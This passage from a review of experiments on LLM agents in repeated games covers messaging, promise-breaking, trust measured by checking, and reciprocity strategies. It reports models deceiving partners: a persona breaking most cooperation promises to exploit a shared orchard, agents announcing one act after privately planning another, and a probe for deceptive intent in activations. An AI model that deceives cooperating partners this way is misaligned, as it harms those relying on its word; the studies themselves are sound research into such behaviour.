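The first two rows account for most of the average effect. In silent play, 91.5 per cent of Qwen agents switched actions after every round, whereas an agent that chose at random with any fixed probability would switch at most half the time. The Qwen agents did this even in Harmony, where switching away from cooperation always loses points. Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency not to repeat the last answer would produce this pattern, but they did not test this by varying how the prompt displayed earlier rounds. So for Qwen and Granite, the messages may mostly have interrupted a quirk of text generation. I expect that part of the effect would vanish in a model without that quirk.

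Infrequent switching doesn't by itself show cooperation, because an agent can defect steadily. In these games, though, messages also raised the rate of cooperative acts by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round. With messages, play became clearly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and clearly less steady in five, all five of which involved Falcon or Gemma in a social or team setting.

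### Predicting acts from messages

The usual measure of how well messages predict acts is mutual information, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Suppose an agent cooperates in half of all rounds, so its next act has one bit of uncertainty. It says "I'll cooperate" half the time and "I'll defect" the other half, and it does what it says 90 per cent of the time. Reading the message reduces a partner's uncertainty from one bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the agent cooperated half the time after either message, the mutual information would be zero.

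This number measures predictability, not honesty. An agent that always did the opposite of what it said would score a full bit, while one that promised cooperation in every round and always kept its word would score zero, because neither its messages nor its actions ever varied. Experimenters therefore also need to report the share of broken promises.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* gives both figures for Gemma-3-12B, which played 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. Each agent had a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona, and the deceptive agents' prompts included instructions to mislead others for their own benefit. After choosing its action, each agent wrote one sentence, which its partner read before the next round. The researchers measured how much that sentence revealed about the writer's next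 action beyond what the last visible moves showed.

The benevolent persona's messages carried 0.50 bits of information and the neutral persona's carried 0.49. The deceptive persona's messages carried 0.02 bits, because it promised cooperation almost regardless of what it did. It broke 84 per cent of its promises to cooperate, while the neutral persona broke 1.1 per cent and the benevolent persona broke none.

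Each message arrived after the move it accompanied, so agents could use it to explain a defection and propose a fresh start. In one game, such a message led both agents to cooperate again after two rounds of mutual defection. Neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09 in silent play and 0.22 with messages. This change in forgiveness is relevant to measuring reciprocity. The comparison is slightly flawed because the silent prompt also told agents that they could not communicate "in any way", which might itself make a model warier.

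The same channel had a different effect in a public goods game. Four agents shared an orchard, and in each round every agent chose to harvest apples or to clean up waste. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two agents had to clean for the waste to stay level. Cleaners earned nothing that round. The table gives the average payoff per round when one deceptive agent joined three others:

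| Group | Deceiver, silent | Deceiver, with messages | Each other agent, silent | Each other agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With three benevolent agents** | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| **With three neutral agents** | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

The deceiver pledged to clean in 43.1 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, and the others cleaned more than they had without communication. The group's total payoff rose in both cases, so reporting only the total would have hidden the loss to three of the four members.

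*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* attributes the contrast to the structure of the games, because an agent can withdraw cooperation from a single lying partner but not from a single member of a group. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment used one small model, and the two games also differed in group size and prompt. The experiment also can't show how often models deceive on their own initiative, because the deceptive agents were instructed to deceive.

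### Swapping and replacing messages

An experimenter can test whether messages affect the receiver by holding the history of a game fixed, changing only the latest message, and seeing how the receiver's next choice shifts. Lorè and colleagues did this with recorded games. They gave each model the same decision with a different message, read off the probability of each action, and calculated how much switching those probabilities implied. The table gives the reduction in expected switching compared with no message, in percentage points, so a negative number means that the message increased expected switching.

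| What the agent read | Qwen | Falcon | Granite | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner's real message** | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| **Its own message, labelled as the partner's** | 13.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| **Unrelated text** | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| **Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's** | −8.2 | −0.5 | −10.9 | −6.4 |

Qwen responded to the content of messages, since a real message steadied it by 21 points more than unrelated text with the same label. But Qwen's own words, presented as the partner's, worked just as well as what the partner had written. Any sensible remark about the game may have been enough, even if it carried no information about the partner.

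Unrelated text affected Falcon as much as a real message did, so an experimenter who ran only the first test would have wrongly credited communication with the effect. Granite's result is harder to explain, because messages cut its switching by more than 70 points over whole games, but the latest message alone made no difference. The effect must have built up in some other way, perhaps through earlier messages or the agent's own statements.

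In a second experiment, Lorè and colleagues inserted standard messages, one about mutual benefit and one about putting oneself first, after the partner had either cooperated or defected. Changing from the first message to the second moved Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points in one direction after cooperation and by 24.3 points in the other direction after defection. An average over both histories would have hidden much of this response. Gemma had seemed almost unresponsive to messages in the first experiment, so testing a single kind of replacement isn't enough to conclude that an agent ignores its partner.

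These experiments measure steadiness. To test whether promises affect cooperation, an experimenter should replace "I'll cooperate" with "I'll defect", keep everything else the same, and record how often the receiver cooperates.

### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, can search them for traces of a message or a lie. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* reports training a simple classifier on Gemma's activations from 1,261 rounds in which the deceptive persona had promised to cooperate. The classifier ranked the rounds in which the persona intended to defect against those in which it intended to cooperate without error. A classifier given the agent's private reasoning did no better than chance.

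The classifier may have detected the word the model was about to say rather than a lie. The researchers recorded the activations just as the model declared its act, and the two groups differed in which act it was about to declare, so the coming word alone would have been enough to separate them. The perfect score is also less impressive because only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere. A better test of deception would compare defections after a false promise with defections that the agent had openly announced.

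Lorè and colleagues altered the models' activations. They identified a pattern that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones, and removed it while Qwen and Falcon played the Prisoner's Dilemma. At one late layer of Qwen, this raised switching from 6 to 70 per cent. The model stayed confident in each individual move, so the removal had not just made its choices random. But they did not remove a random pattern for comparison, and the two kinds of message also recommended different acts. The result shows that steady play depends on something in that layer, but not that it depends on the meaning of the messages.

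### Promises that the experimenter assigns

Even when a promise is informative and the partner listens to it, the speaker may break it when breaking it is to the speaker's advantage. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured how often this happens in six one-shot games with groups of three to five. They assigned every promise themselves, telling each model in the prompt what it and the others had "publicly announced", then asking for its actual move. All nine models therefore faced exactly the same temptations. On average, they broke 56.6 per cent of their promises.

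The researchers classified each broken promise by its effects, assuming that all the other agents kept their promises. A broken promise is win-win if it helps the agent without hurting the group, selfish if it helps the agent at the group's expense, altruistic if it helps the group without benefiting the agent, and sabotaging if it benefits neither.

One of their examples shows why the sorting matters. Three agents share a lake, and each may catch up to 5 fish. If they catch more than 9 in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The model has promised to catch 2, and the other two have promised to catch 4 each.

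| Model's catch | Total catch | Lake | Model's payoff | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 8 | survives | 0 | altruistic |
| **1** | 9 | survives | 1 | win-win |
| **2** | 10 | collapses | 0 | promise kept |
| **3, 4 or 5** | 11 to 13 | collapses | 0 | no effect |

The model destroys the lake if it keeps its promise. Catching 1 fish instead saves the lake, earns the model a point and lets the others get their 4 fish each, but the overall rate still counts this as a broken promise.

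The models took win-win deviations 72.9 per cent of the time when these were available, compared with 38.4 per cent for selfish deviations, 27.7 per cent for altruistic ones and 19.3 per cent for sabotaging ones. The labels depend on how the researchers define the good of the group. In the lake game they consider only whether the lake survives, so an agent that promises to take 2 fish and takes 1 from a safe lake counts as sabotaging, even though it harms only itself.

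The figure of 56.6 per cent also needs a baseline, which is how often an agent would break its promises if it ignored them. Because the assigned promises were spread evenly over the possible moves, such an agent would break them half the time in the three games with two moves and five times in six in the three games with six moves, an average of 66.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly that, Gemini 3 Flash's was close at 68.2 per cent, and Qwen3-30B's was far below at 29.4 per cent. A high rate in this test may therefore mean only that a model ignores its assigned promise.

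The models' explanations fit that reading. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In about half of the cases, the reasoning didn't mention the promise. The share ranged from 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 83 per cent for GPT-5-mini. But this omission is weak evidence that the models were unaware of breaking a promise, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and some companies filter the reasoning that their models display.

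### Promises that agents make themselves

One objection is that the model never decided to make the assigned promise, and might reasonably treat the announcement as an incidental fact in the prompt. Shi and colleagues reply that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own too. That doesn't follow, because an agent that chooses its own announcement can always keep its word by announcing what it already plans to do.

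Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let agents make their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. In single-model groups, agents broke 49 per cent of their announcements on average. In the first round, before anyone could respond to a broken promise, they broke 70 per cent.

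So the objection doesn't explain away the broken promises. The comparison also doesn't show what difference ownership makes, because the models, group sizes and number of rounds all differed between the two studies. An experimenter could isolate the effect of ownership by letting a model make its own announcements in one set of one-shot games, then assigning the same announcements to fresh copies of that model in the same situations.

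In about four-fifths of the cases where an agent broke its announcement, its private plan had already named a different act from the one it announced. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which all players suffer unless one makes a sacrifice. There it usually announced the act it had planned and then did something else. The planning prompt may have encouraged some of the deception, because agents had to state separately what they would do and what they would say.

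The results agree only partly with cheap-talk theory. In the Weakest Link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that expects high effort from the others has reason to match it. This made honesty profitable, and Claude kept all 1,000 of its promises and earned the maximum. But in the first round, GPT-5.2 broke 57 per cent of its promises and Llama broke 72 per cent.

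In the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, although all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke more than 96 per cent of their announcements. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, which left everyone with 2 points, while Llama announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and its groups earned 2.99 out of a possible 3. The rate of broken promises alone therefore does not show whether a model cooperates.

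Agents can also become more honest without cooperating more. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent of its promises in the first round and 5 per cent in the last, but its payoff stayed close to what agents get when nobody contributes. It had learned to announce truthfully that it would give almost nothing. Claude's broken promises fell from 100 to 8 per cent in the same game, and its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its contributions grew along with its honesty.

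The models also responded differently to other agents' announcements, which lost some of them points when Shi and colleagues had different models play together. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, while Claude and GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing every other announcement. The gap was much smaller in most of the other games, where the points an agent loses by believing a false announcement go less directly to the liar.

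## Measuring trust between agents by what they leave unchecked

An agent that can't be sure of a partner's promises must still decide how much to rely on that partner. An experimenter can measure this trust by asking the agent what it thinks of the partner, seeing how much it risks on the partner's conduct, or counting how often it spends resources to check the partner's work. These measures can produce opposite results for the same agent.

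### What agents say about a partner

In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) compared the trust that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 stated with how the models behaved. They tried to create trust between two copies of a model through small talk, a scripted friendly history, or a prompt describing a long collaboration. They then gave the model an 18-item psychological questionnaire, investment games, and arguments meant to change its mind on a disputed question.

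After a few rounds of small talk, GPT-4o expressed much more faith that its partner would never let it down, although the partner had done nothing to earn it. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the model was just being agreeable. Across the various ways of building trust, questionnaire scores had either little correlation or a strongly negative one with the other two measures, so the methods that made a model profess more trust did not generally make it invest more.

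*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between stated trust and bets in eight models tested in 2024. Every model's average trust rating was higher for human experts than for algorithms. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. Most models favoured the algorithm, often even when it had been right half the time and the expert 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the tests with newer models in January 2026, the ratings were close to neutral and the bets mostly followed the track record.

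An agent may judge another accurately but not act on that judgment. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The others kept numerical trust scores, which identified the saboteur within a few games. But the scores significantly improved outcomes only when the prompt also explained how to use them. Agreement rates then rose by up to 23 percentage points.

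### Why stakes and checks are harder to fake

An agent can say it trusts its partner without risking anything. If it passes 8 of its 10 units to an unreliable receiver in the trust game, it loses most of them, and if it uses a partner's work unchecked, it bears the consequences of any error. Both acts are therefore better evidence of trust than answers to a questionnaire, provided that the prompt tells the agent to maximise its points.

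The amount an agent sends in the trust game still depends on caution and generosity as well as trust. An agent that sends 2 units may doubt the receiver or avoid all risks, and one that sends 6 may expect repayment or be giving money away. Some people give even when the receiver can't return anything. An experimenter can run that version of the game as a control. If an agent that sent 6 units in the original game still sends 5, only 1 unit depended on the hope of repayment. A second control, in which a lottery with known odds decides the return, would show how the agent treats risks that don't depend on anyone's conduct.

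In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that sending money in the trust game is itself a cooperative act, so the game merges trust with the cooperation that trust is supposed to explain. They instead define trust as reduced monitoring. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's point that, beyond some level, the more someone monitors another person, the less they trust them. Experiments on checking measure only behaviour, however, and some researchers would call unchecked acceptance "reliance" and keep "trust" for an attitude. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws this distinction for people using AI.

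Counting checks doesn't separate trust from caution either. Some agents check everybody, and any sensible agent checks more when an error would do more harm. The experimenter therefore needs to know how often the same agent checks a partner it has no history with when the stakes are the same.

### When a check is worth its price

If a check always finds an error and prevents the loss, an agent should check when the cost of checking is lower than the expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a check costs 1 and an error costs 20, the agent should check when the error rate is above 5 per cent. It should therefore check a partner that is right 90 per cent of the time, where the expected loss is 2, but not one that is right 97 per cent of the time, where the expected loss is 0.6.

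The agent has to estimate its partner's reliability from experience. Suppose it starts from a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every reliability from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. After s successes and f failures, it estimates the chance that the next job will be right as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). With no failures, this reaches 95 per cent after 18 successes (19/20). With one failure, it takes 37 successes (38/40). At exactly 95 per cent the agent is indifferent, and any further success makes checking a waste. The table gives the number of successes needed to reach the break-even point when a check costs 1:

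| Loss from an error | Reliability needed | Successes, no failures | Successes, one failure | Successes, two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 75% | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **20** | 95% | 18 | 37 | 56 |
| **100** | 99% | 98 | 197 | 296 |

An agent that checks a partner after 50 flawless jobs may therefore be too suspicious if the penalty for an error is 20, but sensible if the penalty is 100.

This agent ignores the order of results, so a partner that fails once and then succeeds 37 times gets the same estimate as one that succeeds 37 times and then fails. If partners can change, it makes sense to give recent results more weight, as Sarker and colleagues did in one of their trust scores. If each result's weight shrinks by 10 per cent whenever a new one arrives, a failure followed by ten successes gives an estimate of 85 per cent, and ten successes followed by a failure give 77 per cent. But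 the agent then never accumulates more than ten jobs' worth of evidence, so its estimate stays below 92 per cent even for a flawless partner, and at a loss of 20 it would never stop checking.

The rule also treats each check in isolation, although a check may teach the agent something it can use later, or may reveal nothing that would change its next decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) accounts for this by calculating the best choices over three successive decisions in 324 scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 97 per cent of the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62 per cent.

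Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where no available test was worth its cost. In one of these, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. But in 15 other scenarios, the best first move was to divide the work in a slightly more expensive way that would show how reliable a partner was, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the cheaper option in 14. Frequent checking can therefore reflect poor judgement about the value of information, regardless of how much the agent trusts its partner.

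### How agents that stop checking can win

A player using tit-for-tat needs to know what its partner did in every round. Most models of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma provide this information without reducing the player's payoff. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) deducted from the payoff for checking and asked whether a strategy that checks less could do better.

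The model's trusting strategy begins as tit-for-tat. Once its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the strategy cooperates unconditionally and checks only a quarter of the rounds. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat. An exploiter strategy can take advantage of this by cooperating until its partner starts cooperating unconditionally, then always defecting. The other strategies in the model are tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect.

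The payoffs differ from the standard ones in this reference. Each player earns 1 a round from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector earns 2 and its victim loses 1. Each check subtracts 0.25 from the checking player's score. Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each, and two trusting players earn about 46.3 each. An exploiter facing a trusting player defects about four times before a check catches it, and finishes with roughly 10. If the trusting player checked only one round in 50, the exploiter would finish with about 64, more than the 49 a loyal partner would earn.

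Han, Perret and Powers placed all five strategies in a model population of 100 whose members tend to copy higher-scoring players. In games of 50 rounds, the trusting strategy was the most common when each check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3. When checks reduced it by much more, the population mostly defected. The trusting strategy also needed to keep checking occasionally, and it did better in long games. In games of about 20 rounds, it succeeded only at medium stakes. At very low stakes, the payoff lost to checking was too large relative to the gains from cooperation, and at very high stakes, exploiters took over.

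The model's assumption that the exploiter knows exactly when its partner will relax its checks counts against trust, while its assumption that checks are never wrong favours it. Bashir and colleagues extended the model to the users and developers of AI systems. In their version, safe and widely used systems last only if the penalty for unsafe ones exceeds the extra cost of safety and it is practical for users to check at least occasionally. These results follow from the payoffs and the assumed strategies, so they don't show whether a particular language model will stop checking a reliable partner.

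### Chen's escape-room experiment

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with six model snapshots, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Four agents, A to D, are locked in a room and need a four-part password. Each can solve one arithmetic puzzle that gives one part. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

Each agent starts a game with four coins. In each round it can pass, pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, who keep their remaining coins, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, a randomly chosen agent dies.

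Agents A, B and C were copies of the model being tested. D was a scripted program that held the fourth puzzle, and Chen chose the games in which its answer would be wrong. The agents were never told about D's errors and had to infer them from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a volunteer.

For the baseline, Chen used a memoryless version of each model, which reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. In the other conditions, the agents carried a running summary from game to game. The table gives the average number of checks per game, and the share of them aimed at D:

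| Snapshot | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Change | Checks after D failed in game 1 | D's share, no memory | D's share after D failed in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
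| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was reliable, the four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini is harder to classify because it made few checks to begin with. Chen describes its drop as small but statistically significant in the main text, but reports in the appendix that the margin of error includes zero.

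When D failed in the first game only, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at D, while the two Claude models checked D no more than its usual share. Chen describes the Claude models' behavior as suspicion of the whole team, but when D failed in the first two games, both Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at D.

Failures could also undo trust that had already formed. When D was right for three games and then failed twice in a row, Opus averaged 2.51 checks a game, compared with 1.33 when D never failed. Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. Checking declined as D answered correctly again, but for most models it didn't return within the 11 games to the level seen when D never failed.

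Chen also compared two failures in a row, in games 1 and 2, with two failures spread over games 1 and 5. D received 57 per cent of Sonnet's checks after the adjacent failures and 24 per cent with the spread ones. For Opus, the shares were 53 and 37 per cent. The spacing of the failures affected whom these models checked but barely changed the total number of checks.

The comparison is slightly uneven because Chen scored only the games in which D was right. With adjacent failures, all nine of those games came after the second failure, but with spread failures only six did. If Opus had aimed no checks at D in the other three games, and its checks were spread evenly, its share in the remaining six would have been about 55 per cent. The difference in timing could therefore in principle account for Opus's whole result. For Sonnet, the same calculation gives only 36 per cent, well short of 57,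 so the spacing effect is more convincing for Sonnet than for Opus.

Models that checked little and acted quickly tended to score higher. GPT-5.1 earned the most in all six conditions, from 3.80 coins per agent per game when D never failed to 2.60 when D failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash always came last, with 0.69 to 1.17 coins. In the conditions with failures, 99 per cent of its agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable but fell to 1.92 after two adjacent failures, while Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

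Chen concludes that models which form trust earn more, but how much a model checks overall matters at least as much as how far its checking drops. GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust by Chen's measure, yet with a reliable D it earned 3.44 coins, more than either Claude model, because its agents spent less on checks. The results also depend on the game's penalty for waiting. If a wrong password had killed the whole team and waiting had carried no penalty, Gemini 2.5 Flash's caution might have been an advantage.

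### Does less checking mean more trust?

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the models learned to save coins. Chen replies that an agent that was only saving coins would check less whatever D had done. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus all checked more after an early failure than with a flawless D, which supports this reply. Sonnet's results support it less well, because it made 2.20 checks a game with a flawless D and 2.19 after an early failure. Most of its drop from 5.30 may therefore have come from experience of the game and not from D's record. Sonnet did respond to D's record in other conditions, where it checked D specifically after two adjacent failures.

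It's also unclear whom the models had learned to trust, because the main measure counts checks on all teammates. Multiplying GPT-5.1's checks by D's share suggests that it checked D about 0.2 times a game without memory and 0.06 times when D was reliable. Nearly all of the drop of 2.4 checks therefore came from checking copies of itself less. It may have learned that its teammates were reliable, or that the team usually escaped if someone volunteered at once. Chen quotes an Opus agent that cited both D's reliability and the team's recent single-round escapes. But the agents' explanations can't show why they checked less, because, as *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) notes, a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it made a choice.

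Ordinary updating on evidence is less of a rival explanation, since Chen counts acting on a partner's record as trust. Chen argues, though, that the models did more than count failures, because spread-out failures provoked less suspicion than adjacent ones. Giving recent results more weight wouldn't explain this, since the spread-out schedule has the more recent failure. But the agents may not have noticed both failures. They might have been checking D less by game 5, and they wouldn't see an error that nobody checked and that killed no volunteer. An experimenter could test this by announcing D's result after every game.

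The samples are small, with five runs of each model for the reliable partner and ten for each schedule of failures. The partner in every run was a single script that never reacted to being checked, so the experiment can't show how trust develops between two agents that adapt to each other.

### What the checking rule predicts

A wrong password in Chen's game costs the volunteer at most four coins, and a check costs one, so the first row of the earlier table roughly applies. An agent that starts from a uniform prior should stop checking D after two successes if D has never failed, after five if D has failed once, and after eight if D has failed twice. If D fails in the first two games of an 11-game run, such an agent should therefore stay suspicious for most of the remaining nine. Because the rule predicts long suspicion after repeated failures, that suspicion isn't by itself evidence of a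 grudge.

Any competent agent should also check a reliable partner less and one that has failed more. If it can tell who made an error, it should concentrate its checks on that partner. Checking the whole team can still be reasonable in this game, because a volunteer's death doesn't show which part of the password was wrong.

The other findings are specific to particular model snapshots. The rule doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash keeps making more than five checks a game among reliable teammates, or why GPT-5.1 blames D after one failure when Opus doesn't. It also doesn't predict any effect of spacing if the agents noticed every failure.

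An experimenter could test whether an agent follows the rule by changing the size of the loss. If the loss rises from 4 to 20, the agent should require 18 successes without a failure before it stops checking, instead of 2. An agent that stops at the same point in both versions is following a habit, even if that point is right for one of them.

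## Measuring reciprocity and retaliation between two agents

Checking a partner's work is useful only if the agent acts on what it finds. In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents see each other's past moves automatically, so an experimenter can study how they respond separately from whether they check. The main measures are how reliably an agent reciprocates cooperation and what it does in the rounds after a defection.

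### Five strategies

Many strategies can be described by the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this notation for players that remember only one round. The last column of the table shows what two copies of a strategy average per round in a very long game when 1 per cent of their moves are flipped at random.

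| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected | Payoff with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.25 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** | 100% | 33% | 100% | 33% | 2.97 |
| **Grim trigger** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | about 1 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.95 |
| **Extortion, factor 3** | 69% | 0% | 54% | 0% | about 1 |

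Generous tit-for-tat copies its partner but forgives some defections. Researchers use the name for a wide range of forgiveness rates. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* applies it to rates from 10 to 90 per cent, so a study needs to state the rate as well as the name.

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, because the victim switches and the other player stays. Both then earn 1, so they both switch back to cooperation. This recovery depends on simultaneous moves. When players take turns instead, *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a payoff of 106.5 for win-stay lose-shift against itself, close to tit-for-tat's 104.5 and far below the 190.0 of two unconditional cooperators. Win-stay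 lose-shift is also easy to exploit, since it cooperates every other round with a partner that always defects.

Extortion is a more recent discovery. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* reports Press and Dyson's proof that a player who remembers only one round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy sets this relation so that the player's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the partner's. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* calls that multiple the extortion factor and notes that tit-for-tat has a factor of 1.

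Suppose an agent always cooperates with the extortioner in the table. In the long run, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the agent averages 1.91 points per round and the extortioner 3.73. If the agent always defected, each would average 1. Cooperating therefore gains the agent 0.91 and the extortioner 2.73, three times as much. No other way of playing against this extortioner earns the agent more in a long game, so an agent that cares only about its own points should always cooperate.

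### How much forgiveness errors call for

Tit-for-tat's average payoff of 2.25 doesn't depend on how rare the errors are. Each player copies the other's last move, which was itself a copy of an earlier one, so only errors change the moves they pass back and forth. Errors flip cooperation and defection at the same rate, so in the long run each player cooperates half the time. The two players' current moves are also independent, because they come from separate chains of copies. All four combinations of moves therefore occur equally often, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

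Rarer errors only delay the decline. At a 1 per cent error rate, two tit-for-tat players average 2.95 over the first ten rounds but 2.46 over the first 200, so a ten-round test with rare errors would barely show the decline.

Forgiveness solves it, but too much forgiveness invites exploitation. Suppose an agent forgives a share *g* of defections and the game is long. A partner that defects once gains 2 points, because it earns 5 instead of 3. If it then goes back to cooperating, it meets retaliation with probability 1 − *g* and earns 0 instead of 3 in that round. Defecting once doesn't pay as long as

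3 × (1 − *g*) ≥ 2, that is, when *g* ≤ 1/3.

A partner that always defects earns 5 when the agent forgives and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4*g*. This average is at most 3 when *g* is at most one half, so one third is the stricter limit.

The limit on forgiveness depends on the game. If the continuation probability is 0.8, the game may end before the agent retaliates, so it can safely forgive only one defection in six. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* used a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting on a cooperator, which halves the gain from a single defection and raises the limit in a long game to two in three. A forgiveness rate of 30 per cent could therefore be prudent in one study and leave the agent open to exploitation in another.

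A little forgiveness provides most of the benefit. With 1 per cent errors, two players that forgive one defection in ten average 2.91, compared with 2.97 for those that forgive one in three. (Messages can also help players recover, as the tests of communication showed.)

### What Axelrod's tournaments showed

Tit-for-tat's win in Axelrod's first tournament depended heavily on two other programs. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores. Each pair played 200 rounds, and steady mutual cooperation earned 600 points. The top eight programs never defected first, so they all scored about 600 against one another. Their ranking depended mostly on their games against two less cooperative entries that Axelrod called kingmakers. Against one of these, tit-for-tat scored 597 and the grim-trigger entry only 207.

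Tit-for-tat averaged 504, just ahead of the runner-up's 500. If we remove the two kingmakers and recalculate the averages from the published scores, tit-for-tat drops to 490 and ranks eighth out of 13, behind every other program that never defected first.

Rapoport and colleagues also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, and the original runner-up won 30 per cent. They also ranked the programs by how many partners each had outscored, which put tit-for-tat last because it can never finish ahead of its partner. This ranking is a weaker objection, since a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is trying to earn points, not to beat its partner.

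Tit-for-tat's win in the second tournament was more robust. When Knight and colleagues added between one and four newer programs to the original field, it still won 61 to 85 per cent of the tournaments. But when they flipped 1 per cent of moves, the average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Borufsen's program can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation, which had been of little use in a cooperative field without errors.

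*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies. Axelrod's results are good evidence that a simple reciprocator can earn a high total score without exploiting anyone if enough of its partners reward cooperation, but they don't show which strategy is best for an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet.

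### How to profile an agent

The experimenter first chooses fixed opponents that will expose the agent to all four results. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used five fixed strategies and did not tell the model the name of the game or which kind of opponent it faced. The experimenter then counts how often the agent cooperates after each result.

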